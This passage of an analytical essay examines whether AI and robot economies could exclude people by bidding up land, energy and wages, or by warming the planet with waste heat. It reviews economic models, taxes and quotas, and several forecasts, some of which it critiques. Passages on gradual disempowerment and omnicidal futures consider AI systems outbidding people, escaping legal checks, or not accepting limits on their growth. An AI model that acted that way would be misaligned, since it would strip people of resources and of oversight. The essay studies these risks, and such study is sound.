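In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note on industrial expansion by robots that build more robots, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) think that shortages probably won't stop the expansion. They argue that resource bottlenecks have never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, replaced scarce ones with common ones and got better at mining. Forecasters who predicted otherwise have often been wrong. They also argue that it must be physically possible to build capable machines without rare metals, since the human body is made mostly of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. They concede that resources could still be a bottleneck along the way.

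The argument is fairly persuasive for metals. Aluminium, for example, has replaced copper in power lines. The argument is also partly right about land. Between 2011 and 2019, the output per hectare of typical new American solar farms rose by 25 to 33 per cent. But electricity use growing at a rate of 0.15 a year would more than triple in eight years, so improvements of that size would delay a shortage of land without preventing it.

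Crop yields may be harder to raise than they used to be. Much of the gain during the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in the twentieth century, came from plants that put a larger share of their growth into grain. Leger and colleagues say that this share is now close to its theoretical maximum. Food from bacteria could get around this limit, but at present prices it would be a poor option for people who struggle to buy grain.

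Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final constraint. To estimate how many robots the Earth could support, they suppose that machines use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Today's solar farms turn about 5 per cent of sunlight into electricity, so they would have to cover the planet's entire surface, including the oceans. Even panels with no gaps between them and an efficiency of 20 per cent would cover a quarter of the surface, and land makes up only 29 per cent of it. Unless the machines got part of their energy from other sources or put panels at sea, an expansion that overcame every metal shortage would eventually take most of the land on which people grow food.

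The historical record shows that total output kept growing, but not that every user of a scarce resource kept access to it. American farms, for example, overcame the limits of horsepower by switching to tractors, which did not benefit the horses. Machines that overcome one shortage can multiply until another resource limits them, and people may need that resource too. Overcoming a shortage of copper or gallium could therefore lead to an earlier conflict over land.

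## Prices, wages and property: who can keep buying what they need

In an economy, people usually experience scarcity as higher prices. If solar developers bought up wheat fields to power data centres, shops would still sell bread, but it would cost more, and the people with the least money would cut back first. Applying the R* rule to people and AI therefore means asking how high a price each can pay and still persist.

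### Break-even prices

This formula gives the break-even price, the most that a user can pay for an input and persist:

break-even price = (income − other costs) / amount of the input needed

A bakery that takes in $100,000 a year, spends $80,000 on everything except electricity and uses 50,000 kilowatt-hours can pay up to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it closes if the price rises above that.

Growing demand for a resource in fixed supply pushes its price up until only the user with the highest break-even price can keep buying it. This is the reverse of R* competition, in which consumers draw a resource down to the lowest level at which any of them can persist.

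An experimenter can measure an alga's R* without any competitor present. The parallel fails because a worker's break-even price depends on the wage, and a competitor who does the same job more cheaply drives the wage down. AI could therefore both raise the price of land and reduce the wages people use to pay for it.

The other difference favours people. An alga can grow only on the resources it takes up, but a person can get income from property, relatives, charity or the state as well as from work. Pensioners, for example, earn no wages but still outbid many businesses for heating.

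### A worker and a machine bid for land

Suppose a region has a fixed amount of land, which can grow food or hold solar panels. A worker needs 0.2 hectares for food and $1,000 a year for everything else. A machine that does the same work needs 0.01 hectares of panels but costs $2,900 a year in hardware and repairs. (These figures are invented.) Machine owners compete, so the price of the work falls to what a machine costs to run, and no employer pays a person more than that.

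| Yearly rent per hectare | Wage | Worker's upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,920 | $1,400 | $1,520 |
| $5,000 | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $3,100 | $5,000 | −$1,900 |

At a rent of $10,000, the wage barely covers subsistence. At higher rents, the worker still has a job and earns slightly more than before, but the wage no longer pays for food.

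Higher pay wouldn't help the worker keep the land, because it would raise the amount the machine's owner could bid by much more. At a wage of $3,000, worker and machine both break even at a rent of $10,000. If richer customers bid the wage up to $3,100, the worker's break-even rent rises to only $10,500, while the machine's doubles to $20,000 because it needs much less land for each unit of work.

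As machines get cheaper, the rent at which the worker's wage no longer covers upkeep falls. If the machine's costs other than rent halve to $1,450, the worker falls short at a rent of about $2,370. If those costs drop below $1,000, the wage doesn't cover the worker's upkeep even when land is free.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people will always have something worth selling because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo made famous. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less to make that good than others do, so even someone who is worse at making everything has one.

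In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith applies the principle of comparative advantage to AI. He describes an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Compute is also limited, so using it for one task means giving up another. Suppose a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the appointment. Using the compute for engineering and the doctor for the appointment produces the most value, $2,200, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

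The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects anyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works through an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
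| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both hot dogs and buns. It still saves an hour by baking 30 extra buns, which takes eight hours, and trading them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken nine. Sylvania saves five hours by making only hot dogs.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing, and it leaves out the land that feeds them. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if Sylvania's land would save it two hours in some other use, Freedonia gains more from the land than from trade. Yudkowsky's examples are horses after cars arrived, and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

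The two writers disagree less than this suggests, because Smith concedes the point about upkeep later in the post. Comparative advantage protects the secretary because the investor's time is limited in a way that the secretary's is not. Compute limits AI without limiting people, but both need energy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, Smith writes, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith gives precedents for markets diverting resources from local people. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and historians think growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

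Smith's optimism therefore depends on a constraint specific to AI. One candidate is the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote in a new introduction that many readers had missed this condition, and he called for laws to stop data centres taking too much of the land and energy people need.

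Such laws could matter even if chips stayed scarce, because a population limited by one resource can still use up another that its rival needs. A shortage of chips protects people only if it keeps AI small enough to leave them the land and power they need.

Other replies concern the size of the wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but the benefit could be as small as five cents.

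### Models of wages after full automation

How far wages would fall depends on what else production needs besides labour. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined this in 2018 with a model in which machines can do any work that people do:

Y = F(K, H + M)

In one economic model, output depends on capital, such as buildings and tools, and on labour, which humans and machines both supply. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds. An extra machine makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. In the simplest case, investors then add capital until the wage returns to its original level.

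That recovery fails if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Wages then fall as the number of workers grows, as they do in Korinek's own model of humans and machines, and landowners collect the gains. Even if wages hold up, higher housing prices can leave workers worse off.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe this as a return of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations tend to outgrow their means of subsistence. They expect the early stages to go well for people, since AI would at first mostly need resources like silicon, which people hardly use, and would compete with them for land and energy only later.

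In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) adds land to a standard equation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is all labour, human and artificial, W is the fixed amount of land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add to 1. If labour and capital both grow n-fold, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, thousandfold growth halves the wage, and millionfold growth cuts it to a quarter.

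That decline is slow, and a single doubling of A would cancel the effect of thousandfold growth, so wages may well rise while technology keeps improving. The equation's assumption that land's share of income stays constant is favourable to workers. If other inputs replace land less easily, the share rises as land gets scarcer, and wages fall faster. Barnett's long-run pessimism comes from the view that technology can't improve for ever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

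Wages could also fall much sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the railways and factories they work with. If a is 0.6, increasing labour tenfold without adding capital would cut the wage by 60 per cent. Barnett's personal guess, which doesn't come from the equation, is that there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100.

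Barnett also explains why wages would not recover. In an economy with only human workers, wages below subsistence eventually reduce the number of workers, and the labour shortage raises wages again. Once AI can do the same work, it fills the gap, much as B used up whatever A left in the chemostat.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a more hopeful result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Once AI can do everything that growth depends on,

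wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

If replacing a worker takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could produce $300 a year elsewhere, that worker earns $30,000 a year. People may keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because automating them isn't worth the compute. But those jobs pay less than the compute could produce elsewhere, because otherwise somebody would automate them.

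Smith expects the value of a unit of compute to keep rising as society gets richer, which would let wages rise too. But in Restrepo's basic model, that value settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output grows with compute, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. His proof has some of them moving to a hypothetical zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. If that were worth more than their current work, it would already have happened in a competitive economy. But Restrepo acknowledges that the proof breaks down when production needs other finite resources, such as land for farming and building, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

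Restrepo thinks the resulting harm to workers would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand supplies of land and energy. Wages and land rents combined would also still rise, and people own the land. But tenants don't receive land rents, so a rise in the combined total is no reassurance to them.

In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) criticise the same weak point. They argue that the result holds only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labour, and they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers would move from partial to full automation, which may not benefit them.

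Workers could be priced out of tools and machinery as well as land. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI produces more than people do from each unit of capital in every task, it will outbid them for that capital. Human workers would then earn only what they could make with their bare hands, even while capital was accumulating quickly.

The models are more consistent with each other than their conclusions suggest. Full automation by itself needn't lower wages permanently if investors can expand every other input to production. But a fixed input that both workers and machines need can push wages below subsistence, although nobody knows how soon it would start to affect them.

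### Property, taxes and quotas

Low wages exclude people only if wages are all they have. In the example, a worker who owns 0.19 hectares of land can always buy enough food, however high rents go, because their rental income rises as fast as the cost of food. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse, because people also get income from investments.

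But many people own little or nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to produce ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors eventually owning nearly everything. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says Trammell and Patel see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

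A tax on land could be enough to prevent exclusion. Suppose the region has half a hectare for every worker, and the government takes half of all rent and divides it equally. At a rent of $20,000 a hectare, everyone receives $5,000 a year, which covers a worker's upkeep without a wage. The payment grows as the machines bid up the rent. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such a tax needn't reduce output, because landowners can't reduce the supply of land.

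Taxes on AI itself are harder to set, because AI's owners can respond by building less of it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AGI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. A heavy tax now leaves less AGI to grow and be taxed later, so the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. They also assess taxes on robots and compute, publicly owned investment funds, and windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits.

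Whether a transfer keeps covering a worker's upkeep depends on its size and on whether it adjusts to prices. A pension fixed at $3,000 would cover that upkeep at a rent of $10,000 but only 60 per cent of it at $20,000. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest adjusting payments regularly to the price of scarce resources.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider reserving the resources themselves for people. People already own much of the world's land, and if the law stopped them from transferring it to AI, they could keep using it whatever its price. Energy is used up as people consume it, so the law would have to grant permanent rights to a yearly amount. Korinek and Stiglitz think a ban on sales may be necessary because owners would be tempted to sell. AI may be more patient than people, and it could earn more from the land and so offer more than another person would. But the ban would deny owners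 a price that some would gladly accept.

People with enough money can buy food as long as somebody grows it. A quota protects the supply by reserving farmland for food, so other users can't bid for it. Rules that cut off data centres before households in a power shortage work on the same principle. In ecological terms, a quota creates a refuge where AI's lower costs don't matter.

Any of these measures would defeat the argument for exclusion, which assumes that nothing keeps AI's resource use in check. They can work even if people are far less productive than AI, but only if courts enforce property rights, governments collect the taxes, and AI systems or their owners obey.

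### If states no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that those requirements would continue to be met. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people for work, taxes and soldiers. A government that lets its population sicken or starve loses all three. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work, both shares could fall, and institutions would then depend much less on people.

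Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on transfers or investment income, while AI controls a growing share of the economy and makes more of its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures. Only absolute disempowerment resembles competitive exclusion, but it could follow from relative disempowerment if people lost the ability to defend their transfers and property.

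Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process, compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper says most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent oil money on public services and jobs while allowing citizens little political power, which looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has kept both its democracy and its welfare state, so a state that stops depending on taxpayers doesn't always lose the institutions it already has. But oil states still need human police, soldiers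 and officials, and a state that ran on AI might not.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents and holding them liable, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI may discourage work less than taxing people does, because AI may have no real use for leisure. Pensioners are some evidence that voting can protect people who do little paid work, since in many democracies they have defended their benefits very effectively. But they are safer than people in a fully automated economy would be, because today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

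Kulveit and colleagues accept that people would keep the vote at first. They worry that wealth buys influence over laws and public opinion, so each loss of economic power makes political safeguards easier to weaken, and weaker safeguards allow further economic losses. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes the related criticism that economists often let AI change the numbers in their models but assume that the structure of society stays the same. Secure property is probably the most important of these assumptions in the wage models, because the people in them survive low wages by owning things.

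People also have some leverage over AI as savers, because part of the investment that automation needs comes from what households save out of their wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that very rapid automation can undermine its own funding by cutting those wages. Like the need for human repair crews, this leverage protects people only early on. It ends at "breakaway", the point at which income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to fund further automation.

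If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a safeguard becomes more likely to fail as time passes. If the yearly risk of failure started at 1 per cent and doubled every 20 years as people's economic role shrank, the safeguard would have an even chance of failing within about 35 years, compared with about 70 years if the risk stayed at 1 per cent. Failures would also be harder to reverse, because the people trying to restore the safeguard would have less power than those who enacted it.

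This argument gives a plausible mechanism but no measure of its strength, and no country has yet had an economy that could run without its people. The token-tax proposal concludes that governments should pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to. Early legislation helps only if later governments find it hard to repeal, which is a reason to give people land or shares outright rather than payments that a legislature has to renew every year.

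## Waste heat and damage to the human habitat

People who own farmland are protected from high rents, but they still can't grow food if the climate becomes unsuitable for any crop. The argument so far has been about one population using up supplies that another needs. A population can also die out with plenty left to eat because its surroundings have become unlivable. In very sweet grape juice, for instance, yeast eventually dies from the alcohol it produces while there is still sugar left.

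Habitat damage affects human R* mainly by raising the loss rate. The human population loses about 1.4 per cent a year, and births add at most about 5 per cent. If heat or pollution tripled the losses, human R* would rise more than tenfold. If losses exceeded 5 per cent, no amount of food could sustain the population, so a law reserving farmland for people would not save them.

Some of the power plants that serve AI already pollute the air. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest data centre operating in the United States, with roughly 770,000 chips and a power draw of nearly a gigawatt. Nitrogen oxides irritate people's lungs and help to form smog, but they do little harm to chips or turbines. Regulators can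 require equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a plant's exhaust, and satellites can help check that the plant complies, but no such equipment can get rid of heat.

### The capacity to shed heat

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A chip turns its electricity into heat immediately, while a car turns the energy in its fuel into heat through its engine, brakes and tyres. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

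The planet's capacity to shed heat fits Tilman's definition of a resource. Every user of energy uses a little of that capacity and leaves the planet slightly warmer for everyone else. The equivalent of R* is the hottest climate in which a population can persist, so the population that tolerates more heat has the advantage.

Rising heat would probably kill people before it stopped AI hardware from working. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) cites a human limit of 35°C wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At that point sweating no longer cools the body, and people die after about six hours. A processor commonly runs at 70 to 90°C, so air at 50°C can still cool it. People could retreat to air-conditioned buildings, but most crops, livestock and wild species would still be outside.

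Heat causes problems for machines too. Computers and solar panels have trouble in deserts, and chip factories need tightly controlled temperatures. Machines plausibly tolerate more heat than humans do, but nobody has measured how hot a climate a whole machine economy could withstand.

Heat is harder to share out than land or electricity. Winds and ocean currents spread it around the planet, so the only refuges would be cold places such as polar regions and high mountains. Nobody owns the capacity to shed heat, so it has no price unless governments set one. A company that builds a power station pays for the land and the turbines but not for the warming it causes.

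### The energy-balance equation

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much warming energy use would cause. They start from a simple balance between the heat a planet's surface gains and the heat it loses:

(S/4) × (1 − A) + ½ × εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

- S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing by four spreads it over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disc that faces the sun.
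- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- ε is the share of the surface's infrared radiation that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere sends half of this back down, which explains the ½. Greenhouse gases raise ε.
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, which relates a surface's temperature to the power it radiates.
- T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.
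- Q is the heat from energy use, in watts per square metre of the planet's surface.

With these values, Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If T₀ is the temperature without any heat from energy use, the equation rearranges to

warming = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 watts, nearly 70 times as much. Data centres account for about a quarter of one per cent of world energy use, so their direct heat currently has almost no effect on the global climate and matters far less than their carbon emissions.

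The table shows the warming at higher levels of energy use, taking T₀ as 288 kelvins, or 15°C.

| Energy use compared with today | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 510 | 20 | 6°C |
| 1,000 | 40 | 11°C |
| 4,300 | 172 | 42°C |
| 10,000 | 400 | 80°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 degrees could collapse global biodiversity, because species that depend on one another would disappear together. At about 12 degrees, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At about 42 degrees, the air could become so humid that the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

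The equation omits feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, to warm the planet by about 3 degrees. A hundredfold increase in energy use might therefore cause warming closer to 3 degrees than 1.2. Balbi and Lingam also regard their calculated temperatures as underestimates.

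### Warming around data centres

Waste heat could matter sooner near its source. A one-gigawatt data centre on 800 acres gives off about 310 watts per square metre of its site, more than an average square metre of Earth absorbs from sunlight.

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, looked for this warming in satellite records of ground temperature from 2004 to 2024. They compared temperatures at thousands of data-centre sites outside dense cities before and after the centres opened. The ground was 2.07 degrees warmer on average after opening, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 degrees. Average warming was still 1 degree at 4.5 kilometres and was detectable up to 10 kilometres away. About 340 million people live within 10 kilometres of the sites.

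Waste heat is very unlikely to explain these figures. The researchers' database lists more than 11,000 data centres. Dividing the electricity that all data centres used in 2025 among 11,000 sites gives an average of about 5 megawatts each. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, that is 0.08 watts per square metre. The energy-balance equation gives a warming of about 0.02 degrees, even if the wind carried none of the heat away.

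The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, points out that the study attributes the warming to waste heat only implicitly. Masley thinks the cause is almost certainly the building itself, since roofs and other hard surfaces get hotter in the sun than the fields they replace. This could easily explain warming on the site, but not warming several kilometres away unless other construction happened there too. Ground temperature can also be much higher than air temperature, as in a car park in summer. The study is therefore weak evidence that waste heat from data centres is harming their neighbours.

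### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal and uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Solar panels mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. For panels that turn all the sunlight they absorb into useful power, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

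where P is the power supplied and Aₛ is the share of sunlight that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of power, compared with at least one watt from fuel.

Real panels do less well because they waste most of the light they absorb. Suppose a panel reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and turns 20 per cent into electricity, and the ground beneath it used to reflect 30 per cent. Generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity takes five kilowatt-hours of sunlight, and the panel absorbs one kilowatt-hour more of this sunlight than the bare ground would. A nuclear plant releases about three kilowatt-hours of heat for the same electricity. Over bright desert sand that reflects 40 per cent, the panel would add 1.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Panels would therefore add the most heat in the deserts where solar farms would spare the most cropland.

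Solar power is also limited. If perfect black panels covered the whole planet, they would supply about 8,500 times today's energy use, and the planet would warm by 27 degrees. Supplying 1,000 times today's use with panels of 20 per cent efficiency would take more than half of the Earth's surface. A machine economy of that size would therefore leave other life with either a hotter environment or less sunlit ground.

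### Robots that build robots

At the industrial era's average growth rate of about 2 per cent a year, energy use would increase a hundredfold in about 230 years. Davidson and Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion" in which growth could become much faster. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, extremely small machines would do the building.

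Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population might at first double in about a year. In 2022 American manufacturers produced goods worth about half the value of their plants and equipment. If factories made only more factories, manufacturing capacity would double in about two years at that rate, and better management by AI could shorten this time.

The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does the job of a labourer paid $40,000 a year. It works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen the doubling time to a year or two, and free planning and design work by AI would shorten it again.

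These estimates are rough, as Davidson and Hadshar admit. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of working factory robots took six years. A factory's output can't all go into building new factories unless mines, power stations and transport expand at the same pace. That expansion can be slow. New gas plants, for example, face long waits to connect to American grids.

Davidson and Hadshar also say that world energy use has room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the energy came from fuel, including nuclear fusion, the energy-balance equation implies that the planet would warm by about 11°C at the lower end of that range and 80°C at the upper end. The average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C today to 26°C or 95°C. Machines could perhaps increase energy use that much, but most of the biosphere would be gone before they did.

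Most of the warming would come late in the expansion. Suppose 100,000 humanoid robots exist at the start, slightly more than companies had made by 2025, and each uses 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Their number would have to double 21 times for them to match the world's present energy use, ignoring the energy their factories use. At that point, their heat would warm the planet by only about 0.01 degrees. Ten more doublings would raise their energy use to about 1,000 times the world's present use, enough to warm the planet by nearly 12 degrees.

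With one doubling a year, the robots' heat would cause almost no warming for 21 years and then become disastrous over the next ten. The expansion could speed up, though. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If the rate doubled after every three, all 31 doublings would take about six years.

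That acceleration is the weakest part of the estimate. It extends cost trends from ordinary industries over a billionfold increase in production. In the most aggressive version, the robot population eventually doubles in less than a second, which strongly suggests that the trend doesn't extend that far. Davidson and Hadshar themselves use fruit flies and rats as guides to how fast complex machines could multiply, and conclude that doubling in days or weeks is the limit.

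### Forecasts with dates

Several recent papers calculate when heat would become intolerable. Nachtrieb and Smith find that the oceans would reach boiling point in 67 years, which they call the Kelvin Limit. Naudé estimates that this would happen about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Zhu and Zhu (2026) give the shortest deadline in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, where they expect the Earth to cross a critical ecological threshold within 6.5 years.

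| Forecast | Time | Limit | Assumed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 67 years | Surface at 100°C | All energy use grows by 15% a year |
| Naudé | 26 years after superintelligence | Surface at 100°C | World output grows by 35% a year |
| Zhu and Zhu | 6.5 years | 0.3°C more warming | None; Earth keeps gaining heat at today's rate |

Nachtrieb and Smith's growth rate comes from data centres, but they apply it to all the world's energy use from the start. If only data centres grew that fast and all other energy use stayed constant, the planet would reach boiling point in about 100 years. They also ignore the greenhouse effect, a smaller error that makes their date too late because they start from about −18°C instead of 15°C. Correcting only this error gives 62 years.

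*The Kelvin Limit* points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface was hot enough to boil water, at 100°C. If all energy use grew at 15 per cent, warming would reach 12 degrees in about 46 years. If only data centres' energy use grew, it would take about 86 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that high energy prices or a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth first. In their simulation, however, energy use keeps growing until the oceans' supply of fusion fuel runs out in 2200, even though by their own physics waste heat would have boiled the planet well before then.

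Naudé's forecast depends on superintelligence raising economic growth to 35 per cent a year and keeping it there for decades. Naudé also assumes a correlation of 0.9 between economic growth and growth in energy use, and multiplies the economic growth rate by that figure. But a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much energy each extra dollar of output requires. Even taken as intended, the multiplication gives energy growth of 31.5 per cent a year, not the 35 per cent used in the final step. The forecast should be 30 years, the figure Naudé gives elsewhere in the paper.

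Naudé has a stronger reply to people who expect efficiency to solve the problem. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that erasing one bit of information must release, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Zhu and Zhu estimate that today's chips release about 100,000 times that minimum, so they could still become much more efficient. But data centres' electricity use has grown quickly despite large efficiency gains. If those gains ran out, energy use would have to grow at least as fast as conventional computing.

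All these boiling calculations also leave out the time water takes to warm. At the heat release Naudé calculates for boiling, the oceans would need more than 70 years to reach 100°C if energy use stopped growing at that level. The surface would warm faster, within about a decade, so the delay would not save people.

Zhu and Zhu reach 6.5 years by a different method. They calculate that warming the planet by another 0.3 degrees, to 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels, takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They divide this by the energy the Earth currently gains each year beyond what it loses to space, about 2.19 × 10²² joules.

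Nearly all of that yearly heat gain comes from greenhouse gases. Human energy use releases about 6.5 × 10²⁰ joules a year, or 3 per cent of the gain, and data centres account for less than a hundredth of one per cent of the gain. Zhu and Zhu call the whole gain "un-emitted waste heat", and in their equation they label the part that doesn't come from AI as human waste heat, although they say that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's direct heat is minor today. The 6.5 years is therefore a rough estimate of when ordinary climate change will reach 1.5 degrees, not a forecast about AI's heat.

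Zhu and Zhu add that uncontrolled growth of AI could shorten the time to four or five years. To shorten it even to five, AI would have to release an average of about ten times as much heat over the whole period as all human energy use does now. Data centres would need to grow several thousandfold almost immediately. Zhu and Zhu also expect the ecosystem to collapse irreversibly at 1.5 degrees of warming. Governments chose 1.5 degrees as a target because the risks increase with warming, but climate scientists don't generally expect a global collapse at that point.

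The Earth has no fixed maximum rate at which it can shed heat, although *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series, describes it as already near maximum capacity. In Balbi and Lingam's equation, each degree of warming lets the planet shed another 3.3 watts per square metre. People still face a limit because they can't live at the temperatures at which the Earth would shed enough heat.

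The growth rate affects the date more than any other assumption. At 1 per cent a year, energy use would take about 700 years to cause 12 degrees of warming. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation has to stop growing, move its energy use into space or die out. They also mention reflecting more sunlight away. Cancelling the heat from 1,000 times today's energy use would require reflecting about 17 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would leave less light for crops and solar panels. Moving into space would take time, and it is unclear whether AI would accept that delay.

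### Extinctions that come later

Habitat damage can doom a population long before it disappears. In 1994 Tilman and three colleagues studied this using the model of habitat sites described earlier, in which a strong competitor displaces a weak one but colonises empty sites more slowly. If a share D of the sites is permanently destroyed, the strong competitor eventually holds

1 − D − m/c₁

of all the sites, where m is its death rate and c₁ its colonisation rate. With the earlier values of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, the strong competitor holds half the sites in an undamaged habitat. Destroying half of all the sites is therefore enough to doom it, even though half the habitat remains.

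The decline can be very slow. If people destroy 55 per cent of the sites at random, the strong competitor still occupies 22.5 per cent just afterwards, and takes about 520 years to fall to a thousandth of that. Tilman and colleagues called such delayed losses an extinction debt. A survey of species soon after the damage would miss most of them. A weak competitor that colonises at 0.5 a year would eventually spread from 10 to 25 per cent of the sites, because its rival had gone.

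The model suits plants that scatter seeds better than it suits people, who can foresee a decline, choose where to move and restore land. A decline could still affect people through the species they rely on, such as the insects that pollinate crops. Direct heat is easier to reverse than most habitat damage. Carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm for centuries, but if machines stopped using so much energy, the surface would lose most of the extra warmth within a few decades, although species that had already died out would not return.

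### Extinction that nobody intends

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how industry could kill everyone without anyone wanting that result. They sort omnicides, events that kill all or almost all people, by who, if anyone, intends the killing. They offer a story for each category to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction.

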